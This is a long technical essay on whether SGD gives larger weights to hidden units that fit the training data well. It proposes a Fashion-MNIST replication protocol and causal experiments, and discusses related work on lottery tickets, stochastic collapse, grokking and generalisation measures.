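where $d_g$ is the difference between group $g$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of groups. A value of −1 means that the groups with the largest weights have the lowest losses, in perfect order. Ranks are safer than an ordinary correlation because one group with a huge weight can't dominate the result, and because the relationship needn't be a straight line.

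With twenty groups and no real link, $\rho$ has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a value of −0.3 for a single class is weak evidence of one. Averaging over the ten classes gives one number per network. Suppose ten networks give −0.42, −0.35, −0.51, −0.28, −0.44, −0.39, −0.30, −0.47, −0.36 and −0.40. Their mean is −0.39 and their standard deviation is 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −0.44 to −0.34. If positive and negative values were equally likely, all ten would have the same sign with probability 1/512.

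There are many possible combinations of ranking, group size and score, and someone who tries enough of them will find one that gives the expected slope. Researchers can prevent this by choosing one main analysis before training and reporting the others as checks.

### A protocol

This version keeps the original network and data, so that the results are comparable with those from 2020.

1. Train the 200-200-10 ReLU network on the 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training pictures with plain SGD, for 30 passes and from at least ten random starts. Leave out dropout and penalties on the weights. Report the step size, the minibatch size and the final training loss.
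2. Save the network before training, at ten evenly spaced points in the first pass, and after every later pass.
3. In the final network, remove the dead units and report how many there were. Compute every remaining unit's contribution to each class, its raw weights and how often it is active.
4. For each class, rank the units by contribution and divide them into groups of ten, dropping any left over at the end. This is the main analysis. Repeat it with raw weights, and with groups of one, five and twenty.
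5. At every checkpoint, standardise the activations and train a linear logistic probe on each group to separate its class from the other nine. Train it to convergence on 30,000 training pictures, and score it on the other 30,000 and on the 10,000 test pictures.
6. For each group, record the loss before training, the final loss and the sum over whole passes. Report the sum over the first pass separately, so that its closely spaced checkpoints don't dominate the total.
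7. Score fifty random groups of the same size in the same way. Repeat a sample of the probes with shuffled training labels, which should give a loss of about 0.33, and with randomly rescaled units, which should change nothing.
8. Compute the rank correlation for each class, average over the classes within each network, and give the mean and confidence interval across networks. Do this for the summed loss, the final loss and the loss before training.
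9. Count the pairs of groups on which summed and final loss disagree, and give the share in which the group with the lower sum has the larger contribution. Compute this share separately for each network too.

A clearly negative correlation between loss and both raw weight and contribution, at every group size from five to twenty, would confirm the published association. If the correlation is just as strong when loss is measured before training, the association was probably present at random initialization. If that correlation is much weaker, the association developed during training, but only an experiment that intervenes on training could show whether better fit led to more weight or the reverse.

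## How to tell whether SGD does the selecting

A clear link between weight and fit would not show that good fit made the weights grow, or that SGD played a part. To test this, an experimenter has to track units from the start of training, or change one part of training and see how the weights change. Most of these tests take little compute on a network as small as the 2020 one.

### Predicting final weights from early fit

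The simplest test needs no extra training runs. Before training, a unit's outgoing weights are random and have nothing to do with how well the unit fits the labels. If the units that fit better at that point end up with larger weights, their starting outgoing weights can't be the reason. A regression across the units of one network, for one class at a time, estimates both influences:

$$\log C_j^{\text{end}} = \alpha + \beta_1 \log C_j^{\text{start}} + \beta_2 F_j + \text{error}.$$

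Here $C_j$ is unit $j$'s contribution to the class score (its centred weight times the standard deviation of its activation), and $F_j$ is 0.33 minus the loss of a one-class probe on the untrained unit. If $\beta_2$ is 5 and two units start with the same contribution, the one whose probe loss is 0.02 lower will typically finish with a contribution about 11% larger.

A clearly positive $\beta_2$ would support the causal reading. If $\beta_1$ is positive and $\beta_2$ is near zero, luck at the start explains more than fit does. The regression should also include how often each unit is active, since this could affect both its fit and its growth.

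The experimenter can repeat the regression from a later checkpoint, such as the end of the first pass through the data. By then weight and fit have influenced each other, so the starting contribution must also be measured at that checkpoint. Adding the unit's alignment with the residual to the regression would show whether fit still predicts growth after controlling for alignment.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on patterns in a network's input layer instead of hidden units. They trained networks to add whole numbers modulo $p$. Each network represents each number as a list of adjustable values, called an embedding, and passes two embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units. In trained networks, the embeddings place the numbers around several circles, each with its own frequency. The random initial embeddings contain a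 faint version of every possible circle, but usually only three to five survive training.

One experiment trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, giving each network new random hidden layers and a new random dataset. The share of runs in which a circle survived had a correlation of 0.85 with the circle's starting signal, meaning its squared magnitude in the embedding. The starting signal would predict the outcome of a single run less well, because each share is an average over 50 runs.

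They also changed the signals by hand. When they made one circle's signal much stronger than the rest, that circle survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, the circle rarely survived. In another version, they gave two circles a substantial signal and all the others almost none. The strongest circle always survived, but training sometimes strengthened one of the weak circles instead of keeping the second-strongest.

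This is good evidence that starting size affects final size, but much weaker evidence that fit affects it, because a circle's signal measures its size, not how well it predicts. No circle can do the task alone. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle, the network couldn't add. With two circles its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

A circle's growth over the first four steps, which is closer to the idea of alignment, also helped to predict survival. A linear classifier that used both starting signal and early growth identified the survivors with 83.8% accuracy, but this shows predictive power only if they balanced the two classes. With $p=59$, which they used in at least one experiment, there are 29 circles, so if three to five survive, predicting that every circle dies would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The networks also had strong weight decay, which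 shrinks every circle that the loss doesn't maintain, so the competition may come more from weight decay than from SGD.

### Randomising the outgoing weights

A more direct way to control for luck in the starting weights is to train twenty copies of the network, each with a different randomly drawn final layer but the same starting weights in both hidden layers and the same minibatch order. If a unit ends up with a large weight in most copies, the cause is what the unit computes or its scale. If its final weight varies across copies along with its starting outgoing weights, those starting weights matter more.

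The same runs also show whether larger outgoing weights make a unit fit the data better. Each unit starts with the same incoming weights in every copy, so if it learns the labels sooner in the copies where its outgoing weights are initially larger, those larger weights are causing the better fit. Freezing the final layer at its random values and training only the layers below would isolate this effect.

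A simpler version starts every outgoing weight at the same absolute size, with a random sign. If the link between weight and fit is as strong as before, differences in starting size didn't create it. If most of the link disappears, the 2020 result probably reflected, in large part, which units started with large weights.

Another useful comparison changes only the order of the minibatches. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues did this with sparse parity, where the input is a list of plus and minus ones and the label is the product of a few of them, at positions the network has to discover. Networks with the same starting weights took about the same time to learn the task whichever examples they drew, but that time varied considerably between different starting weights. The particular examples drawn therefore seem to matter much less than the starting weights.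 But every run still used random minibatches, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without sampling noise.

### Changing how well a unit fits

The experimenter can also change fit directly, for example by shuffling a unit's activations among the pictures in each minibatch. This keeps their typical size but destroys their information about the labels. By shuffling them on a quarter, half or three quarters of the pictures, the experimenter can measure how steeply final weight depends on fit. Shuffling them on all the pictures would reveal little, because the average product of residual and activation would be close to zero and the unit's outgoing weights would barely move.

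Copying a unit can separate fit from alignment with the residual, which shuffling can't do because it reduces both. Partway through training, the experimenter takes a unit with large, stable weights, copies its incoming weights into a dead unit, and gives the copy outgoing weights a hundredth the size of the original's. The network's predictions hardly change, and the copy fits the labels exactly as well as the original. But the gradient on the copy's outgoing weights is also the same as the original's, so if the original has stopped growing, the copy should stay small.

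If the experimenter then deletes the original unit, the error it had been removing returns, and the copy's weight should grow quickly. The copy fit the data just as well before the deletion, so the growth would be due to the loss of the original's contribution. This would show that a good fit isn't enough to give a unit a large weight.

Some interventions need to target the units that end up with the largest weights, which nobody can identify until training is over. The experimenter can train once to find these units, then train again with the same seed and intervene on them early. This requires a program that gives repeatable results.

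### Freezing the hidden layers

An experimenter can freeze the hidden layers at their random starting values and train only the output layer. A unit's weight then can't affect its fit, so any link between the two must come from fit affecting weight, or from something that affects both, such as the scale of the activations. A strong link would show that the 2020 pattern can arise without the hidden units learning anything.

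To test whether SGD does the selecting, an experimenter can freeze the hidden layers at the end of training, discard the trained output layer, and fit a new one to the same activations. The cross-entropy loss for a linear output layer has no poor local minima, and adding a small penalty on the weights gives it a single minimum. A standard solver will find that minimum regardless of how the original output layer was trained.

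Suppose the correlation between contribution and probe loss is −0.40 with the original output layer. If it is −0.38 with the refitted layer, the final activations and the loss are enough to explain the pattern. If it shrinks to −0.05, the pattern depends on how the output layer learned. To see whether this is due to SGD or to the hidden units and output layer learning together, the experimenter can refit the output layer again, using SGD from new random weights.

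As with a probe, the penalty makes the result depend on the scale of the units, so the experimenter should repeat the refit on standardised activations. The penalty also spreads weight evenly over copies of a unit, which gradient descent doesn't do. Either effect, rather than anything special about SGD, could cause a difference between the two layers.

### Minibatches against full batches

To isolate the effect of random minibatches, the experimenter trains one network with SGD and another with full-batch gradient descent, using the same starting weights and step size. With minibatches of 100, thirty passes through the training data take 18,000 steps. The same number of full-batch steps takes 600 times as much computation, which is still manageable for a network with 199,000 parameters.

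The two networks may learn at slightly different speeds, so it is best to compare them at the same training loss, for example at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the link between weight and fit is equally strong in both, minibatch noise isn't needed to produce it. If the link is weaker in the full-batch network, noise contributes. Comparing runs with minibatches of 10 and 1,000 would then be a good check, since the link should be stronger with the smaller batches, which are noisier.

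*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) compares how SGD and full-batch descent change the weights on a network's inputs. In one experiment, the target depended on only some of the inputs. Networks trained with the two methods from the same initial weights reached similar losses. But SGD with small batches shrank the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs towards zero, while full-batch descent left many of them in place. The network trained on full batches also ignored those inputs, but did so in its later layers.

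Their theorem for linear networks shows where the difference comes from. On average, one step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

$$1-\eta a v \quad\text{(full batch)},\qquad 1-\eta a v-\frac{\eta^2a^2c^2}{2b}\quad\text{(SGD)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the batch size, $v$ is the average square of the input, $c$ depends on how much that square varies, and $a$ measures how strongly the later layers use the unit. If $\eta=0.1$ and $a$, $v$ and $c$ are all 1, the full-batch factor is 0.9. The SGD factor is 0.895 with batches of one example and 0.89995 with batches of 100.

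The extra shrinkage in one step is therefore tiny at ordinary batch sizes. Whether shrinkage continues matters more. If $a$ reaches zero before the irrelevant weight does, full-batch descent stops changing that weight. If the labels are noisy or the network can't fit the target exactly, SGD keeps fluctuating after the loss levels off, and those fluctuations keep moving the weights towards zero. A comparison that stops as soon as the loss levels off could miss this effect.

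This is a useful precedent for the 2020 claim because it shows that minibatch noise can change which weights are large at nearly the same loss. But it concerns weights on inputs rather than hidden units. Beneventano and colleagues also explain that the argument is less reliable with ReLU units, because each unit is active on different examples. In their ReLU experiments, some units lost their irrelevant weights and others didn't. Adding weight decay to full-batch descent also removed the irrelevant weights, so SGD isn't the only method with this effect.

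### How gradient noise can remove weak units

Minibatch noise can also remove whole hidden units. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave certain arrangements of weights. If a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, its gradient is zero on every minibatch, so its weights stay at zero. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights likewise stay identical.

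Noise can pull a unit into such a trap even when removing the unit makes the training loss worse. Near zero, both the average change in a unit's weights and the noise are proportional to the weights, so training acts like repeated multiplication by a random factor. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so fifty of each shrink it to about 0.5% of its starting size, even though the average factor is 1.05.

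In their continuous-time model, a weight with average growth rate $\mu$ and noise level $\zeta$ tends to zero if $\mu<\zeta^2/2$. They derive a similar condition for a two-layer linear network that learns several independent patterns. A pattern of strength $s$ disappears if

$$s<\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2},$$

where $\zeta$ is now the amplitude of the gradient noise. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\zeta=2$, the threshold is 0.2. Doubling the step size raises it to 0.4, so a pattern of strength 0.3 would survive at the lower step size and vanish at the higher one. Gradient flow, which has no noise, would learn it in both cases.

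This is the clearest theoretical case of SGD itself doing the selecting. It predicts that weak units end up with almost no weight, but not that the strongest surviving unit ends up with more weight than the second strongest. The result for patterns also depends on special assumptions, such as balanced layers and a particular form of noise.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two large convolutional networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, because ReLU has extra symmetries. They counted a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer, and grouped units with nearly identical weights. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent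 units, as the theory predicts.

Changing the batch size did not have such a simple effect, which doesn't fit well with the theory that smaller batches add noise and so cause more collapse. A larger step size also changes full-batch descent, so the learning-rate results don't establish that random minibatches are responsible. Counts of surviving units also don't show whether the units that vanished were poor predictors. An experimenter could check this by finding units that vanish under SGD but survive under full-batch descent from the same initialization, and comparing their early fit with that of units that survive under both.

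### Sparse and dense sub-networks

In grokking, a network first learns its training examples perfectly while doing little better than chance on new ones. Much later, with continued training on the same examples, its accuracy on new ones rises quickly, often to 100%. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied which hidden units were responsible for the network's predictions before and after this change.

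Merrill and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on sparse parity, using 1,000 training examples in which three of the 40 inputs determined the label. At each stage of training, they removed the units with the smallest incoming weights until the network's predictions changed. The units left at that point are the active sub-network. It was large, or dense, while the network was only fitting the training data, but once the network generalized, it had six units in three runs and eight in the other two. They show that six or eight units are enough to compute the parity exactly. Four would also be enough, but training didn't seem to reach that solution.

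They then traced those few units back through training. On average, the units had about the same weight norm as the others until shortly before accuracy rose. Then their norms grew rapidly, while the norms of most other units slowly shrank. At the same time, the few units became able to reproduce the whole network's predictions on their own. So large weights ended up on the units that generalised well, as the 2020 claim suggests.

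The timing fits less well with the idea that a unit's weight reflects its whole history. The winning units were largely inactive for much of training, and their average norm during that period did not indicate that they would win. Their summed training loss would include this long period, when they probably predicted poorly.

The experiment also used weight decay, and Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity directly to it. The pattern was similar with a tenth as much weight decay, but runs with none, and runs with full batches, would be needed to tell whether SGD contributes anything. They believe that the growth in norm probably caused the small sub-network to take over, but they didn't intervene to test this. An experimenter could identify the sub-network's units in one run, then repeat the run and rescale those units after every step to keep their norms from growing. If accuracy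 still rose at the usual time, the growth wouldn't be necessary.

### Selection or construction

The word "selection" suggests that useful units exist before training and that SGD gives them more weight. Training might instead change units until they become useful. Either process would lead to units that fit the data better having more weight, and both probably happen in an ordinary network.

To measure how much SGD selects useful hidden units and how much it constructs them, an experimenter can freeze the hidden layers at several checkpoints and train a new output layer on each. If the untrained layers already give nearly the final loss, selection is enough. If the loss falls steadily with later checkpoints, training is still constructing useful units. On Fashion-MNIST, random layers would probably do fairly well but clearly worse than trained ones.

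The lottery ticket hypothesis is the best-known version of the selection idea. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a randomly initialised network contains small sub-networks, called winning tickets, that can be trained alone to about the same test accuracy as the full network in a similar number of steps. To find one, a researcher trains the full network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values, and trains again. In larger networks, resetting the weights to the values they had a few steps into training tends to work better.

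The existence of such a ticket doesn't show that SGD found it when training the full network. The procedure uses the final weights to choose the ticket, so those weights aren't independent evidence that training favoured a good one. When trained alone, the ticket may reach quite different weights from those it had in the full network, and other sub-networks might have trained just as well.

Deleting weights also changes what the remaining units compute. Suppose a unit adds input A to five times input B, where the inputs are independent and equally variable, and the label depends only on A. The unit's total has a correlation of only 0.20 with A. Deleting the connection to B raises the correlation to 1 without any training, so saying that the unit detected A all along would be misleading.

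Researchers have argued online about how literally to take the lottery metaphor. Sceptics accept that random networks may contain edge detectors, but doubt that they contain a unit that responds to dogs, since there are vastly more possible functions than units. Defenders reply that the number of sub-networks also grows very fast with network size, so a network needn't be much larger than a given circuit to contain an approximate copy of it. To sceptics, this only shows that deleting connections is a powerful form of training. If a network had connections of every strength between all its units, one could produce any circuit by deleting some of them, but that wouldn't make the original network useful.

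Defenders also point out that no single unit has to respond to dogs. If some weighted combination of units does, gradient descent on the output layer can find it easily. This seems right, so it makes sense to score groups as well as single units. But the sceptics' distinction matters more for the 2020 claim. The gradient on an outgoing weight depends on what the unit does in the full network, so SGD does not initially favour a circuit that works only after the rest of the network is deleted.

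In extremely wide networks, which are almost linear in their parameters, training selects in a fairly literal sense. It fits a combination of functions that were fixed at the start, one for each parameter. These functions aren't hidden units, though, and the units barely change during training, so the theory of these networks can't explain how units learn new features.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, prove a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis in which the useful units may not exist at the start. Their network has one hidden layer. For a label of $+1$ or $-1$, the first gradient for a unit with incoming weights $w$, outgoing weight $a$ and threshold $b$ is approximately proportional to

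$$a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x\;\mathbf{1}(w\cdot x>b)\,\big],$$

which is $a$ times the average of label times input over the examples that activate the unit, with the inactive examples counting as zero. Different units are active on different examples, so their gradients point in different directions. With enough units, some gradients will point close to each of the directions that a good solution needs.

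After this first step, an output layer can make accurate predictions from a small set of the units, and the proof shows that training only that set gives the same error guarantee as training the whole network. In a simpler version, the hidden layer is frozen after one step, and training the output layer alone gets close to the best loss possible with those units. SGD can therefore construct useful units in the first step and select among them afterwards. The size of a unit's first step is also proportional to its starting outgoing weight, so which units benefit most depends partly on chance.

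The proof shows that a good sparse set of outgoing weights exists and that gradient descent on the whole network reaches a low loss. Gradient descent may reach that loss with other weights, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training of the full network gives those units the largest weights. It also covers only two-layer networks.

For one problem, Shi and colleagues compare networks that change their units with pure selection, which only combines fixed features. The data form four clusters in $d$ dimensions, and opposite clusters share a label. Pure selection needs on the order of $d^2$ features to do better than chance, while a network that changes its units needs only about $\log d$ units. With $d=1{,}000$ and ignoring constant factors, that is a million features against seven units.

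Results on sparse parity also favour construction over selection. Barak and colleagues note that a random network has almost no chance of being noticeably correlated with the right answer. If training were a search for a lucky unit, some runs should succeed very early, and wider networks should learn much faster because they have more units to choose from. In a million runs, none succeeded near the start, and beyond a certain width extra units made little difference to training time. Instead, the initial gradient is slightly larger for the relevant inputs, and training amplifies that difference. Barak and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network, gradient flow produces the same long plateau and sudden success, so these don't require minibatch noise.

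Selection may become much easier once training has done most of the construction. In *Neural Thickets* (ICML 2026), Gan and Isola added small random changes to all the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more often a random change improved its score on a given task. Most of the improved versions were specialists, so a change that helped with arithmetic, for instance, might make the model worse at chemistry.

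They used this to adapt models without any gradient steps. Their method tries thousands of random changes, keeps the 50 or so that do best on a small training set, and takes a majority vote among the resulting models' answers. On most tasks it matched or beat standard methods of further training, although some of those used only one answer. Part of the gain came only from better formatting. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 86.7% accuracy. Of this, 12.3 percentage points came from problems it had previously got wrong, and 19.0 points came from answers that had been correct but in the wrong format.

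The method failed almost completely on models without pretraining and helped little on small ones. Gan and Isola consider this compatible with the lottery ticket hypothesis, since good solutions can be rare around random weights and common around pretrained ones. They also tested a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, there were no good solutions near its weights. After the network was trained on several kinds of curve, some random changes to its weights made it better at continuing a straight line. A network trained only on straight lines already did this almost perfectly, so random changes did not improve it.

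Specialists are only loosely comparable to hidden units. Each specialist is a complete copy of the model with every weight slightly changed, not a group of units inside it, and the experimenter chooses the winners by testing them one at a time. SGD never compares candidates this way. The result shows that selection can work well near a trained network, but it doesn't show which units receive large weights during training.

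## What the bias implies for generalisation

Lyle and colleagues concluded that SGD is biased towards functions that generalise well, even within a single network. They argued that SGD gives more weight to groups of hidden units that learn the labels quickly, and that predictors that learn quickly also tend to predict new examples well. Most of the evidence for the second claim comes from comparing whole networks.

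The conclusion could be false even if both claims are true on average. Suppose that, across the groups in a network, weight has a correlation of 0.4 with learning speed, and learning speed has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy on new pictures. The correlation between weight and accuracy on new pictures could then be anything from −0.59 to 0.99. In general, if the two known correlations are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the third lies between

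$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad r_1r_2+\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

When both known correlations are positive, the third is certain to be positive only if $r_1^2+r_2^2>1$.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing each group's weight with its score on test pictures. But on ordinary Fashion-MNIST, a group that fits the training pictures well will usually predict the test pictures well too, so weight might be linked to generalisation only because it is linked to fit. Giving a fifth of the training pictures wrong labels would help to separate fit from generalisation. Some groups would then fit the training labels better because their units had memorised wrong ones, and the experimenter could check whether those groups get more weight than others that predict the test pictures equally well.

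### How well an update carries over

Lyle and colleagues give a reason to expect that a network will generalise if its training loss falls quickly. Each step of SGD uses one minibatch, and the next training loss is measured on a different one. If the loss falls quickly, what the network learns from some pictures must be helping it with others.

Suppose SGD takes a small step on minibatch A and then measures the loss on minibatch B. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses before the step, the changes are approximately

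$$\Delta\ell_A\approx-\eta\,\|g_A\|^2,\qquad \Delta\ell_B\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B.$$

Suppose the gradients are $g_A=(3,1)$ and $g_B=(2,-1)$. A gradient step on A with step size 0.01 reduces the loss on A by 0.10 and the loss on B by 0.05, so half of the improvement carries over to B. If $g_B$ were $(-1,3)$, none of the improvement would carry over.

During the first pass through the data, the network has not yet trained on the pictures in B, so its loss on B is an unbiased estimate of its current loss on new pictures from the same source. The network can't lower this loss by memorising the pictures until later passes.

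If each picture gets one of ten labels at random, no network's expected loss can be below 2.30 during the first pass. A large enough network can still memorise the labels over many passes, and its training loss then falls towards zero while its accuracy on new pictures stays at 10%. In a run of thirty passes, the last 29 allow this memorising. A low sum of losses over the first pass is therefore better evidence of generalisation than an equally low sum over later passes, although it describes the network while it was still learning.

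For Bayesian models, there is also a theoretical guarantee. Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, start from a known bound on the loss that a model can expect on new data, averaged over its posterior. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\text{expected loss}\le \frac{b}{1-e^{-b}}\left[1-(Z\delta)^{1/n}\right],$$

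where $Z$ is the marginal likelihood. Replacing $Z$ with $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the summed loss, gives an approximate bound that falls as the model learns faster. For example, with $b=5$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, an average loss of 0.5 over the course of learning gives a bound of 1.99, and an average of 0.2 gives 0.92. Ru and colleagues use this result as motivation, since the networks in their experiments aren't Bayesian models.

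### A slow start can hide a good model

Lotfi and colleagues object that the marginal likelihood evaluates the prior, whereas generalisation depends on the posterior. A prior that spreads its probability widely can make the data improbable and still lead to a posterior that generalises well, if a few examples rule out the bad solutions.

For example, suppose two models estimate the mean of some measurements that have a noise variance of 1. Both priors are normal and centred on 0, but the vague model's has a variance of 10,000 and the narrow model's has a variance of 0.1. The true mean is 1, and ten measurements average 1. The vague model estimates the mean as 1.0 and the narrow model as 0.5, so the vague model will predict new measurements better, even though the narrow model's marginal likelihood is about 18 times as high.

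The vague model is behind almost entirely because it gave the first measurement a very low probability. If that measurement was 1, leaving out its term puts the vague model ahead by a factor of 3.3. Lotfi and colleagues report that their conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out early terms in this way, correlates with generalisation over a range of dataset sizes. They report that the ordinary marginal likelihood, by contrast, can be negatively correlated with the generalisation of trained network architectures.

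The objection is weaker for groups of hidden units scored with probes. The experimenter trains a new probe at every checkpoint, so even a group that carries no information about the labels has a loss of only about 0.33 when the probe separates one class from the other nine. No single early loss can therefore be large enough to dominate the sum. But a group that learns late can still generalise better at the end than its sum suggests.

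### Ranking network designs by training loss

The best evidence that fast learners generalise comes from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a network design that will perform well after training. Fully training every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Ru and colleagues train each one briefly, add up its training losses and rank the candidates by the total. They then compare this ranking with the candidates' test accuracy after full training.

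They tested several families of image-recognition networks, including the 6,466 distinct designs in a benchmark called NAS-Bench-201 and 5,000 designs from a much larger family called DARTS. With up to half of the full training time, the best versions of their measure ranked the designs more accurately than validation accuracy at the same stage. They also compared 69 settings of a program that wires networks at random. After ten of the 250 training passes, the rank correlation between their measure and final test accuracy was 0.85.

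One experiment by Ru and colleagues comes a little closer to comparing groups of hidden units, because the candidates were sub-networks of a single large network and shared its weights. The researchers trained each sampled sub-network for another 100 to 300 minibatches, added up its losses, and compared the totals with the accuracy the sub-networks reached when trained alone from scratch.

| Family of designs | Rank correlation for summed training loss | Rank correlation for validation accuracy |
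|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| DARTS | 0.30 to 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Summed training loss was clearly the better guide in both families, but the DARTS correlations are weak and the practical gain there was small. The ten designs with the lowest summed losses averaged about 93.6% accuracy, against 93.3% for the ten with the best validation accuracy. These sub-networks were complete classifiers, with no shared output layer that could give one of them more weight than another.

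It is less clear that the whole history of training matters. When Ru and colleagues tried summing the losses from only the most recent passes, the latest pass alone gave the best ranking in every case. That fits the view that early losses are a poor guide to the final network. But early losses apparently contain some useful information, because another version of the measure, which included every pass, did better still, especially early in training. That version gave each pass 0.999 times the weight of the next, so it is nearly a plain sum: over 100 passes, the oldest still has about 91% of the weight of the newest.

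The measure also becomes less useful once many networks have training losses near zero, because their losses then barely differ and validation accuracy is a better guide. Ru and colleagues suggest stopping a little before the first network's loss falls below 0.1. They don't intend it to replace validation accuracy when there is enough time to train the networks fully.

Their results also show why it matters how an experimenter measures generalisation. They give three designs trained on CIFAR-100 as an example:

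| Design | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 70% |
| B | 0.31 | 67% |
| C | 0.69 | 64% |

Training loss ranks these designs correctly, but validation loss doesn't. Design A has the highest validation loss and C the lowest, because the more accurate networks became overconfident about the pictures they got wrong. Lyle and colleagues measured generalisation by test loss in their experiment with whole networks, so anyone who repeats it should also report test accuracy.

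### A disputed sign

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, found a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for seven settings. They stopped each network at a training loss of about 0.01 and discarded those that couldn't reach it. They compared many measures with the generalisation gap, the test error minus the training error. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so the gap was almost the same as the test error.

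The number of steps a network took to reach a training loss of 0.1 had a Kendall correlation of −0.264 with the gap. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so in about 63% of pairs the network that took more steps had the smaller gap. The number of further steps from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no correlation with the gap.

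Jiang and colleagues were right to conclude that slower early training went with better generalisation. They found a negative correlation between the number of training steps and the generalisation gap, which is large when a network generalises badly. A referee for Lyle and colleagues read the negative sign as meaning that networks needing fewer steps generalised better, and suspected that Jiang and colleagues had misinterpreted their own result. Jiang and colleagues' wording is confusing, because they describe a correlation with the speed of optimisation when they had counted steps.

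The settings differ widely, which the overall figure does not show. The table gives the average correlation between steps and gap among networks that differ in only one setting.

| Setting that differs | Correlation between steps and gap |
|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.861 |
| Batch size | −0.664 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 |
| Learning rate | −0.255 |
| Optimiser | −0.030 |
| Width | 0.043 |
| Depth | 0.440 |

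Dropout and weight decay are meant to make the training data harder to fit and to improve generalisation, so negative correlations are unsurprising. The figure for batch size may come partly from counting steps instead of images. A network with batches of 32 takes four times as many steps per pass through the data as one with batches of 128, and smaller batches usually generalise better.

Depth is the exception, and it is the setting closest to what architecture search compares. Deeper networks tended to have smaller gaps and to reach a loss of 0.1 in fewer steps. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on pictures of house numbers, the correlation for depth rose to 0.96. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Ru and colleagues, who varied the design and kept the training settings fixed. Learning speed seems to be useful for comparing designs trained in the same way,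 but misleading for comparing networks trained with different amounts of regularisation.

Groups of hidden units in one network share all their training settings, which makes them more like the candidates in architecture search. But the groups also share a design, so they lack the differences in depth or structure that make training speed informative in architecture search. An experimenter has to measure directly whether training speed predicts generalisation among such groups.

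An average correlation also does little to rule out such failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction under at least one set of conditions. The position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argued that the problem is common. An experimenter who finds that groups with large weights generalise better should therefore check that this holds at several learning rates and batch sizes, and report the worst case as well as the average.

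### Good fit from a misleading feature

Fitting the training data well differs most clearly from generalising well when the data contain a spurious feature, which matches the labels in training but may not elsewhere. Suppose a network has to tell sandals from boots, and in the training pictures 95% of the sandals have a pale background and 95% of the boots have a dark one. One group of hidden units detects the background, so it predicts the label correctly for 95% of these pictures. Another group detects shape and is right for 90%, whatever the background.

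If each group outputs +1 or −1, the label is also +1 or −1, and the two groups make their mistakes independently, the linear regression with the lowest squared error gives background a weight of 0.67 and shape a weight of 0.32. The prediction therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, so it is right for 95% of ordinary pictures but wrong for every sandal on a dark background and every boot on a pale one.

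Researchers measure this failure by worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any group of examples, such as all sandals on dark backgrounds. In this case it is 0%, even though the overall accuracy looks good.

The regression has correctly given more weight to the better predictor of the training labels. That predictor also generalises better to new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, and fails only when the mix changes. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't consider inputs from a different distribution, and that if the training data are biased, a method that improves ordinary generalisation is likely to perpetuate the bias. So whether SGD favours groups that generalise depends on which new examples we consider.

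Suppose we keep both groups of hidden units unchanged and refit the regression on pictures in which half the sandals and half the boots have each background. Background no longer predicts the label, so its weight falls to 0 and the weight on shape rises to 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the two groups. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%, while accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 90%.

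Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose this remedy for neural networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It can work only if the hidden layers have learned the useful feature despite its small weight, and in gradient starvation the spurious feature can stop the network from learning it at all. The method also needs some data without the misleading correlation, and finding such data usually means labelling the background of each picture. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation without Group Annotation* (2024) is one of several later attempts to reduce or avoid that labelling.

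Where last-layer retraining works, a small final-layer weight isn't evidence that a group of hidden units would generalise badly. The weight depends on which features were useful in the training data, and such a group may contain features that are useful when conditions change.

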